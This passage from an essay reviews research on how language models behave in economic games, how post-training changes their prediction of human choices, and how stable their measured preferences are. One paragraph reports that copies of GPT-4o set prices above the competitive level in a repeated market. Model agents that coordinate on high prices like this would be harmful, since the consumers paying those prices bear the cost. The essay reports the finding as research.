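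The match also took some work. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-word answer, it cooperated almost at random. The human pattern appeared clearly only after they had guided Llama through the reasoning in steps and used Qwen to discard answers with logical errors. They had also revised the instructions to say that a player's prize depended only on their own points, because models kept defecting in order to beat the other player. Yet wanting not to fall behind is what defines the envious type, the largest human group, so this revision may have suppressed a human motive along with a misunderstanding. (Llama still cooperated most where *S* was at least *T*, as envious people do.)

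Llama also played 320 games outside the original range. Cera Palatsi and colleagues registered the predictions publicly so that later experiments with people can test them.

### Making a crowd out of different settings

Researchers who want more variety can run a model under several settings. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training stage and wording in a public goods study of Qwen 2.5, and none reproduced the human distribution of contributions. At every model size, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from people was between 0.40 and 0.52. A distance of 0.40 means that, at the contribution level where the two distributions differ most, the share of model players who gave that much or less differs from the human share by 40 percentage points.

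Raising the temperature widened the spread of first-round contributions, but they still had a single peak. In the beauty contest, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average, temperature sometimes had no effect. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model seems to have used the same calculation each time. People's guesses cluster between about 22 and 33, with a smaller group around 50 and above.

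Pooling answers from different settings worked better, raising Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, close to the human 0.200. Teo concludes that researchers should vary the agents rather than the temperature. That seems right for matching the width of the human distribution, but the measure covers only width, and a pool can have the right width even if its members don't represent the people in the human sample. For example, a small model that misunderstands the rules may contribute the same amount as a cautious person without being a substitute for one.

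### Making a crowd out of real people

Personas based on real individuals might supply the missing types. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) built a persona from each of 1,000 participants in an American survey. The survey had used real-money stakes to measure 21 traits, including altruism, trust, patience and willingness to punish. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro play the ultimatum game as these personas, with 100 coins. They set the temperature to zero, so nearly all the variation between agents had to come from the personas.

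Without personas, the models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. With personas, the acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. GPT-4o's distance from the human responders fell by 69%, and Claude's by 58%. Gemini did better with a shorter list of six traits, which cut its distance by 64%.

Offers improved much less. The full list of traits brought GPT-4o's offers 18% closer to the human distribution and Claude's 13% closer. Gemini offered 40 coins almost every time without personas. With a thousand different personas, its offers shifted to around 50 but clustered just as tightly.

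The difference between the roles shows that the personas work best when their traits nearly contain the answer. Several of the traits, such as dislike of having less than others and willingness to punish, come close to describing whether someone would reject a low offer. A proposer also has to guess what the other player will accept, and no trait on the list directly describes that guess. The proportions of each type come from the survey participants, not from the model.

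Kitadai and colleagues took the traits and the human game results from different groups of people. They could therefore compare the overall spread of choices, but not check whether a persona made the same choice as the person whose traits it was given. A simulation could match the overall spread while assigning the selfish choices to the wrong people.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, looked for this problem in foreign-policy experiments. In one, participants chose between responses to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Giving GPT-4o personas built from survey answers brought the spread of its responses closer to people's in two of three tasks. They then checked whether the same characteristics made people and simulated people more sensitive to a change in the scenario. Of 108 possible relationships,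 six were statistically significant only among people, eleven only in the simulation and none in both.

This may be only weak evidence against the simulation. About five of 108 relationships would reach significance by chance even if none were real, so there may have been little in the human data for GPT-4o to reproduce. The result still shows that a realistic spread of answers is not evidence that a model can predict which person would make which choice.

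### Similar text, different choices

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested three models of about the same size with the same procedure, but only one behaved like people. Models also differ in how they play the ultimatum game and in their attitude to risk, although they presumably learned from much the same text.

Newer models differ even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In games of cooperation such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

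Cooperation rates also changed between models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, though that partly reflects size, since the larger and later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The stock of human writing can't have changed nearly as quickly.

A model's default choices therefore probably don't just reproduce what people have written. The way developers select the text, build the model or train it afterwards must also affect those choices. The differences could have several causes, so they don't establish that the model is expressing preferences of its own.

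Capability could explain some of the differences between models, since a model that is better at working out the equilibrium may play it more often. An earlier study by Kitadai and others, quoted in Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, found that models with stronger reasoning played the ultimatum game more as theory predicts and less as people do. Qwen may have followed the equilibrium for this reason. But capability doesn't explain Affonso's results well. The models he tested varied much more in how much they cooperated than in how well they coordinated or how many steps ahead they reasoned. In the last round of a ten-round game, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. Both are strong models, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one of them failing to work out that defecting earns more.

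The selection of text is harder to rule out. Developers filter their data, give some sources more weight than others and seldom publish the full list, so we can only assume that the models learned from much the same text. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen more game theory in training than Llama did. Supporters of the population reading could go further and say that the two models sample different populations of writers. This is possible, but it would make the reading much less useful, because nobody could tell which population a model represents without first collecting data from people.

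Post-training also differs between developers, and its effect is easier to isolate. A base model and the aligned model made from it share their pretraining text, so that text can't explain a difference between their choices.

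## What changes when a model is trained to be an assistant?

If a base model gives away $20 and its aligned version gives away $50 in the same game, the extra $30 must come from post-training, since both learned from the same human writing.

A base model isn't a neutral sample of humanity. Its training text overrepresents people who write a lot on the sites its developers chose to include, and recent collections also contain plenty of text that earlier chatbots wrote. How often people write about sharing is also a poor guide to how often they share. Determining whether the base model or the aligned one is closer to people therefore requires comparing both with human data.

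### Predicting 10,050 human decisions

The largest comparison of this kind in economic games is by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They took 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families, with between 135 million and 72 billion parameters, and tested how well each model predicted what real people had done in four kinds of game. (A few pairs are loose matches. Three of them set a Code Llama model with extra training on Python against an aligned version that Meta built from the general model.)

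| Game | What the person decides | Human decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a division of money that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may know the product's quality and may lie, over 20 rounds | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
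| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make, over 10 rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In all four kinds of game, people played against language models or strategies taken from a model. In the first three, the opponent appeared under a name such as Alice, and nobody told the participants that it was a model.

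Shapira and colleagues had the 240 models predict people's decisions rather than play the games themselves. Each prompt gave the rules and the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and ended with the opening of an answer field. The researchers then read the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer as the next word. If a model gave "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, with the rest going to irrelevant words, its prediction was 54/90, or a 60% chance of acceptance. The model whose predictions correlated more strongly with the actual decisions won the comparison.

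Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues excluded another 245 because at least one model in the pair put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or because neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Base models still won most comparisons without these cut-offs (380 of 480).

Even the models that predicted better did not predict well. In bargaining, no model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.5 with people's decisions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was among the best at 0.45, while its aligned version scored −0.03. Llama 3 70B fell from 0.35 in its base version to −0.36 in its aligned version, which tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted.

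Correlation also ignores the level and spread of the predictions. If people accept three offers 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, a model that predicts 90%, 92% and 94% has a perfect correlation. A base model with a higher correlation than its aligned version therefore better tracked how people's choices vary between situations, but its probabilities could still be far from the human proportions.

### Could the prompts explain it?

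In the main test, base models received plain text and aligned models received the chat format they were trained on. Base models won 9.7 comparisons for every loss. When Shapira and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same format, base models won 5.0 comparisons for every loss with plain text and 5.3 with the chat format. The difference in format may explain some of the gap, but most of it remained.

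The aligned models' disadvantage doesn't seem to come from answering for themselves instead of predicting someone else. When the prompt asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided, base models won 105 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation and lost 3, compared with 101 and 5 under the standard wording. Personas also made little difference. Base models won 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish player, 98 to 4 for a player who valued fairness, and 102 to 4 for one who followed gut feeling. Because both models in a pair got the same instruction, these scores show that the instructions didn't let the aligned model catch up, but not whether they improved its predictions.

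Base models also depended on the prompt ending with a half-written answer field. Without it, the probability they gave to valid answers fell from around 90% to below 10% in some versions, and Shapira and colleagues could not use the results.

The test also reads only a single next-word probability, so the model can't reason before answering. Most people now use models that write out their thoughts first, and this test can't measure how well those models would predict people if allowed to reason.

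### Where aligned models did better

The result reversed when there was no history to take into account. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of base and aligned models on 2,416 two-player games that people had played only once, with about 93,000 human choices in total. The aligned model better predicted the share of people choosing each option in 57 pairs, and the base model did in 14. For 1,001 choices between two lotteries, aligned models predicted better in 62 comparisons and base models in 28.

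Aligned models also won the first round of bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), then lost heavily from the second round on. Only the bargaining result is clear, because the other two margins could easily be chance. These first rounds come from the same people and games as the later rounds, so a change of dataset doesn't explain the reversal in bargaining.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models "normative", meaning that they predict what people are supposed to do. Results from the one-shot games support this. People's choices there were fairly close to the game-theoretic equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.62, and aligned models were closer to it than base models were, at 0.41 against 0.28.

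But "normative" covers two standards here. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the game-theoretic choice, whereas the raters who score a model's answers presumably like cooperation. Shapira and colleagues describe post-training as a push towards cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, yet they found that in one-shot games it moved predictions towards the equilibrium. The two standards often agree, for instance when cooperating is also the most profitable move, but a theory of what post-training does has to specify which one prevails when they conflict.

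The dictator game is one-shot and famous, so these results give no reason to expect a base model to predict human giving better than its aligned version. The study also covered only choices between two or three options, whereas a dictator can usually choose any amount.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a measure that does take level and spread into account. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and scored the models' predictions of what people did using the penalty from pretraining, −log *q*. Post-training made the average fit worse in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The effects were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but they grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models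 kept improving.

Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people less well in every type of experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the aligned models' better predictions in one-shot games and lotteries. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict. An overconfident model can rank the lotteries correctly, and so correlate well with people, but still score very badly each time someone makes the less popular choice. Overconfidence can't fully explain the worse predictions, though, because it wouldn't change which answer a model considers most likely, and Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also picked people's actual answers less accurately.

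They also gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire scores where available. This barely changed how well either kind of model predicted that person's responses. Zhu and colleagues had also found that personas can widen the spread of answers without matching answers to the right people.

### How a reward reshapes the probabilities

To explain why post-training would hurt prediction, Shapira and colleagues turn to a formula for its ideal result. Developers typically reward the model for answers that raters like and penalise it for moving away from the base model. The best balance between the two gives each answer a new probability proportional to

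*p* × exp(*r*/*s*),

where *p* is the answer's probability in the base model, *r* is its reward and *s* is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that a base model playing the dictator game keeps everything 60% of the time and gives half 40% of the time, and that raters score the even split one point higher. If *s* is 1, training multiplies the odds of an even split by *e*, about 2.7, and its probability rises to 64%. If *s* is 0.25, the odds are multiplied by *e*⁴, about 55, and the probability rises to 97%. A moderate difference in approval can thus turn a model that usually keeps the money into one that almost always shares it, which raising the temperature couldn't do.

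The same calculation shows how a model could lose its sensitivity to other players. Suppose a base model cooperates 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated and 30% of the time after a defection. Multiplying the odds of cooperating by 55 in both cases raises these probabilities to 99.5% and 96%. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to less than 4, and the model hardly ever retaliates.

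This is a good explanation of why aligned models' answers vary so little, but a weaker one of why they predicted people badly in repeated games. In the example, the model still cooperates more after cooperation than after defection, so its correlation with human choices would be unchanged. An equal push in every situation also can't easily explain why Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.36. The reward would have to favour different answers in different situations, in ways contrary to what people do. It may well do so, but Shapira and colleagues didn't measure the rewards.

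The formula also doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which developers train the model to imitate good answers, usually before optimising for a reward. If most of the change happens at that stage, the reward can't be the main cause.

### The same models as players

A model can predict people well and still play nothing like them, much as a chess coach can predict a beginner's blunder without making it. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models as players. For seven families of small open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, it compared the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds.

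Assistants cooperated less than base models, although one would expect the opposite if post-training pushes models towards what raters like. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players could see the last 40 rounds, base models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time across four payoff settings. The rate fell to 13% to 16% after supervised fine-tuning and to 9% to 12% after the final stage. In the public goods game, base models contributed 57% to 60% of the time, and the final versions 31% to 42%.

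The base models' cooperation rates were close to half and hardly changed with the payoffs, so they may reflect a failure to fully process the rules rather than generosity. Halving the return on a contribution in the public goods game lowered the base models' rate by about 3 percentage points and the assistants' by about 11. The assistants seem to have cooperated less partly because their choices depended more on what they stood to lose by cooperating. They were also closer to the human average in public goods games, which Affonso puts at 37.7% of what players have, though people seldom play for 200 rounds.

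Post-training also changed how models responded to a longer history of play. When Liu and colleagues let players see 40 previous rounds instead of two, cooperation across six games fell by about 1 point among base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage. Base models in five of the seven families cooperated slightly more with the longer history. Most of the change therefore came with supervised fine-tuning, before training used any rewards. The difference between 8 and 11 points is too small and variable to be sure of.

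Models contributed about 9 percentage points more often in the one-shot public goods game after the final stage, reward training, than before it, but this difference vanished in repeated play. An experimenter who tested only single decisions would have concluded that reward training makes models more cooperative.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a tendency to cooperate that did not come from post-training. The study ran Llama 3 8B on a prisoner's dilemma and converted each layer's output into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the base model, the probability of cooperating rose to about 0.99 in the late layers and stayed there. The aligned version also leaned towards cooperation, but its final layer moved it back towards defection.

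These results count against the idea that a model's niceness comes entirely from its raters. At least some small models already leaned towards cooperation after pretraining, and post-training restrained that tendency. But neither experiment included the dictator game, so the even split in that game could still have a different origin. In Affonso's tests, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Post-training may be responsible for that difference, but outsiders can't check because the companies don't release the base versions of the strongest commercial models.

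### One kind of training, opposite effects

Even the direction of the change varies by developer. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) showed this outside economic games by having models choose between a local custom and someone's personal preference, where either choice could be reasonable. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India could wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot.

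The aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B let people follow their own preference in about a third of cases, much more often than its base model did. Alignment moved Qwen3 4B slightly in the same direction. It moved DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B towards the custom, which the aligned Mistral chose almost every time.

Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta reports training Llama on human judgments of helpfulness and safety, which might teach a model to take a person's wishes seriously, whereas Mistral presents its model mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. Borah and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since the descriptions don't reveal the training data. Raters probably approve of more than one kind of behavior. A polite assistant might respect both custom and personal choice, and post-training can strengthen either.

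This makes it harder to explain the behavior of all aligned models by a single assistant role. If there is such a role, it varies between developers.

### Training a selfish player and a moral one

The comparisons so far test for effects of training that developers did for other reasons. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, instead chose a preference and tried to train it into GPT-4o.

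In a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move, GPT-4o as OpenAI released it cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, compared with 30% for people. When it moved second, it returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, trained to reason about science and code, almost never cooperated in the same game.

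In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates whether the prompt described it as purely self-interested or as someone who balances self-interest with a moral rule. Horton and colleagues did make the same model selfish with a one-sentence persona, but their games asked for a single choice between two allocations. Lu and colleagues asked for a complete plan and a guess about the other player, in an answer of at most 20 characters. GPT-4o may have accepted the selfish persona without having room to work out what a selfish player would do.

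Lu and colleagues generated 400 training examples for each type of player, all prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example included the reasoning that leads to the best plan. The selfish player maximises its own expected points, assuming that others cooperate as often as people do. The moral player gives equal weight to those expected points and, in the spirit of Kant, to the points it would get if the other player followed the same plan.

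In one example, mutual cooperation pays 81 points each and mutual defection 38. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. A selfish first mover expects the other player to return cooperation 28% of the time, so cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or about 47 points. Defecting is worth about 44, so even a selfish first mover cooperates. A selfish second mover responds to cooperation by defecting, which gets it 90. The moral player reasons that if everyone exploited cooperation, it would get 90 half the time and 34 the other half, an average of 62. If everyone returned cooperation, each player would get 81, so it returns cooperation.

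The training worked well in the game it was based on. The selfish version never returned cooperation, while the moral version returned it 89% of the time. The moral version also responded to payoffs in a way the original GPT-4o had not. In one game, mutual cooperation paid only 45 each, while taking turns as exploiter and victim would have averaged 50, so the moral rule no longer favoured cooperation. The moral version returned cooperation 32% of the time in that game, compared with 90% for the original.

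Selfishness transferred less well to other games. In the trust game, the selfish version gave money back 55% of the time, although keeping it always paid more. As responder in the ultimatum game, it always refused the lowest offer of 15 points, even though refusing left it with 10. As first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, it always cooperated, even when its stated beliefs made defecting more profitable. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many games in which opening with cooperation was the right move.

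Some effects did extend well beyond the training examples. Lu and colleagues had two copies of each version set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, although the training examples never mentioned prices. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all three versions charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, the selfish version less and the moral version least. There were only three runs for each prompt.

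### Is a trained preference the model's own?

If a preference is a stable pattern in choices, it can be the model's own even if someone else installed it. People don't choose their first preferences either. A child whose parents praise sharing may grow up to be generous, and we still call the generosity the child's own.

The origin of a model's choice matters if we interpret the choice as a simulation of how people behave. If a model gives half because raters liked that answer, the choice is evidence of what the raters approve of, and only indirect evidence of what people do with their own money. A social scientist could still learn something about norms from it.

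A better objection is that the preference is so easy to replace. A few hundred examples turned a model that returned cooperation 98% of the time into one that never did, and a person's upbringing can't be undone that quickly. This shows that the preference is fragile under further training, which matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune a model, but it doesn't show that the preference was weak before. Most users can change only the prompt, and the original GPT-4o kept cooperating when the prompt told it to be selfish.

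It is harder to rule out that training teaches the model to play a role. Lu and colleagues' selfish player might have learned to imitate an economist's worked solutions, and the assistant that shares might have learned to imitate a considerate person. Lu and colleagues found that removing the prompt's description of the player made only a small difference to how well the models' choices fit their stated beliefs, so if the models are playing a role, they don't need that description to do so.

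A preference differs from an imitation in that it produces the right choice in situations the training didn't cover. The selfish version often failed this test by not taking the 15, which a player who cared only about points would have taken.

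## Do the choices survive changes of wording?

Someone who prefers an even split of $100 should still prefer it when the prompt says "share" instead of "divide", or lists the options in a different order. Neither change affects how much money anyone gets, so a ranking of outcomes can't explain a different choice. If a model chooses differently anyway, an economist who estimates its preferences from one wording has partly measured the wording. (Cook and colleagues' currency market was a harsher test, because it changed the situation along with the words.)

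People aren't perfectly consistent either, and it would be unfair to hold models to a stricter standard.

### How consistent are people?

In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) describe an experiment in which they asked people the same question several times in a row and told them it was being repeated. Even then, 71% of participants varied their answers, almost only on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better.

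Economists have three explanations for this. People may have tastes that change from moment to moment, make mistakes, or want to leave a close decision to chance. In the same experiment, 29% of participants paid to have a coin flip decide for them. In another, participants could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 and give €5 to the other player, or let a coin decide, and about a third chose the coin. So someone who shares one time but not the next may be torn between the two options rather than making a mistake.

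Economists can also look for contradictions between answers to different questions. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) ran dictator games in which a token could be worth more to one player than to the other. (GARP is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which rules out contradictory choices.) Suppose a dictator has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points if kept or 1 point to the other player, and gives away 35. The dictator gets 15 points and the other player gets 35. In a second game, each token is worth 1 point if kept or 3 points to the other player, and the dictator gives away only 5. The dictator then gets 35 points and the other player gets 15.

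No ranking of the outcomes fits both choices. In the first game, the dictator could have kept 36 points and left the other player 28, which is better for both than the outcome of the second game. In the second game, the dictator could likewise have improved on the outcome of the first. Economists score such a contradiction by how much the budgets would have to shrink for it to disappear. Here they would have to shrink by a third of the tokens, so the score is 0.67, where 1 is perfectly consistent.

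Andreoni and Miller's 176 economics students made eight or eleven such decisions each. Only 18 contradicted themselves, and only three scored below 0.95. By comparison, 78% of artificial players choosing at random contradicted themselves over eight decisions, and 95% did over eleven. Most students' giving was therefore consistent with a ranking of outcomes.

The general public is less consistent. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a Dutch experiment on risky choices with 1,182 participants. Their average consistency score was 0.881 and the median was 0.930, according to slides by co-author Silverman (2015). Consistency also doesn't carry over well between settings. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found that people's scores for risky choices in an experiment were uncorrelated with their scores for buying food at a supermarket. A model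 that is consistent in one game but not in another may be no worse than people in this respect.

### Reading a utility from the score for the next word

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster gave their twelve models pairs of investment portfolios to choose from. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return might vary. The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first.

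A language model computes a score for every possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the scores of the two letters, *T* is the temperature and no other word is possible, the probability of A is

exp(*u*(A)/*T*) / [exp(*u*(A)/*T*) + exp(*u*(B)/*T*)].

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The model chooses A 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5.

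Economists have used the same formula to model people's choices since the 1970s. For example, a commuter might value the train at *u*(A) and the bus at *u*(B). Each morning, the weather and the commuter's mood add a random amount to each value, and the commuter takes the option with the higher total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, and *T* sets their size, the formula gives the exact probability that the commuter takes the train.

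Buchanan and Foster therefore treat a model's scores as utilities and the temperature as the size of the random part. A researcher can read these scores directly from a model that anyone can download, whereas an economist has to infer a person's utilities from their choices. Scores weren't available for five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Buchanan and Foster estimated those models' risk attitudes from repeated answers.

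### Six tests of consistency

Before estimating any preferences, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the models' choices were consistent enough to reveal one. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the permitted letters | 0.96 to 1.00 for ten models; 0.90 and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
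| Reflexivity | Gives A and B the same probability when they are the same portfolio | 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.80 for Gemma 2, 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, below 0.09 for the rest |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C after preferring A to B and B to C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 for all |
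| Irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C joins them | 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B |

The models did well on tests of return and risk but badly on tests of presentation. A model that gives 99% to A and 1% to an identical B scores 0.02 for reflexivity, and most of the models scored about that or lower. On the test for irrelevant alternatives, a score of 0.5 means that adding a third option, C, changed the odds between A and B by a factor of three.

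To find out when position matters, Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models the same pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened 14% of the time when one portfolio had a higher return but more risk, and 42% of the time when the two were about equally good according to the fitted formula.

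People similarly waver only on hard questions. Someone who tossed a coin between two equally good portfolios would pick the same position half the time, so the 42% isn't a serious problem. The 14% matters more, because only choices between return and risk can show how much a model dislikes risk. Buchanan and Foster correct for position by averaging over both orders, but a user who asks for advice once gets an answer without that correction.

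The low scores for reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on how far apart a model's scores for different portfolios are as well as on how consistent those scores are. Llama 3.1 8B did best on both tests, but its portfolio scores responded to expected return only about one-fortieth as strongly as Gemma 4's. A model that barely distinguishes between portfolios will hardly change its odds of choosing one over another when a third is added. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of a model to have the same attitude to risk, but with portfolio scores spread over a range one, two or four times as wide. The copies scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively for irrelevant alternatives, so a low score on this test may partly reflect strong preferences.

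### How much risk aversion, and in which words?

To measure risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is worth

μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A model with a larger β is more risk-averse. Suppose portfolio A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20%, and B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. A is worth 6 − 436β and B is worth 12 − 1,369β, so a model should choose A if its β is above about 0.0064. Based on their published β values, GPT-4o should choose A and GPT-4o mini should choose B.

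Buchanan and Foster also tried two other wordings on the seven open models. One replaced the sentences with a compact list, and the other used different but equally neutral phrases, such as "select" for "choose". The table gives β in thousandths.

| Developer | Model | Original wording | Compact list | Other phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
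| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4 | – | – |
| Google | Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 7 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 4 | – | – |

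Buchanan and Foster emphasise the differences between developers, but two models from the same developer can differ nearly as much. The differences between wordings are a bigger problem for the own-preference reading. Ministral was the most risk-averse model with the original wording but average with the other two. Llama 3.1 8B went from strongly risk-averse to almost indifferent to risk when the same numbers appeared in a list. In the example above, it should choose A with the original wording and B with either of the others. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B changed very little, so a single β describes each of them reasonably well.

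Letting the models reason first didn't solve the problem. In the four models Buchanan and Foster tried, β fell by almost half in two and rose by about a quarter in the other two. Position mattered more with reasoning than without it. When portfolios were equally good, the estimated position effect implies that Llama 3.1 8B would choose the first one 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it.

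### Is the score a utility, or just a probability?

The formula alone can't show that a model's scores are utilities. It fits any set of probabilities, because one can always take their logarithms and call the results utilities. For example, a model that completes "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a far higher score than "Lyon", but that doesn't mean it prefers Paris.

Only the pattern across many pairs of portfolios can justify calling the scores utilities. Buchanan and Foster point out that nothing in a model's design guarantees that its choices from separate pairs will fit one ranking. In the seven open models, return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the gap between the two scores, after the correction for position. That is impressive, but Buchanan and Foster had selected pairs that would make β easy to estimate. For pairs drawn at random, the figure was between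 48% and 71%.

However, a regular pattern doesn't establish whose preference it is. The formula describes crowds as well as individuals, so a probability of 73% could be a prediction that 73 of 100 investors would choose A. A model that had learned how investors choose, or had learned from finance textbooks that investors dislike risk, would also favour high returns, avoid risk and rarely contradict itself. The tests support a fairly stable ranking within one wording, but that ranking could come from the model's own preferences, a prediction of investors' choices or what textbooks say about investors.

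Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen β. They calculated the gap in scores that the formula required for each pair and adjusted the model until its gaps matched. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates on new pairs were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Each target is more than three of their own standard errors from its estimate, although Buchanan and Foster write that both lie within the 95% confidence intervals. These differences are far too small to affect most choices.

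This confirms that the method can recover a preference of the assumed form when a model has one, but it doesn't show that untrained models do. Both trained copies also scored 0.99 for reflexivity, up from 0.84, but the training had directly penalised treating identical portfolios unequally. Developers can apparently train position effects away, at least for choices between portfolios.

### Rewording the dictator game

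Einwiller and colleagues' ten wordings of the dictator game also test whether a preference for sharing survives rewording. It did for Claude 3 Haiku and the DeepSeek model, which hardly departed from an even split. But small differences in wording greatly changed how much Gemini 2.0 Flash kept. Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", although both names mean the same thing.

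Some of this variation may come from how the researchers recorded the choices. Each model first answered in its own words and then extracted the two players' shares from its answer. If it swapped the shares at that stage, a selfish choice would be recorded as generous.

Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the instructions that a company puts before a user's message. They tried an empty one, three very short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four long ones from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The short prompts made little difference except to Mixtral 8x7B. DeepSeek's long prompt made the DeepSeek model, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B noticeably more generous, and Grok's had the same effect on Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. Claude's had no significant effect on any model.

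Einwiller and colleagues plot these shifts but don't give the averages. They also describe the DeepSeek model and Llama as changing in one passage and as stable in another, so the exact effects are uncertain. Companies presumably write such prompts to run a chatbot, not to influence how it divides money. If the prompts still change how much a model gives, its default choice in an experiment may differ from what users of a finished product would see. The shifts favour the recall-or-role reading, because a long prompt describes the assistant's character in more detail. Claude 3 Haiku is the exception and hardly changed under any system prompt.

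### Personas and multiple-choice answers

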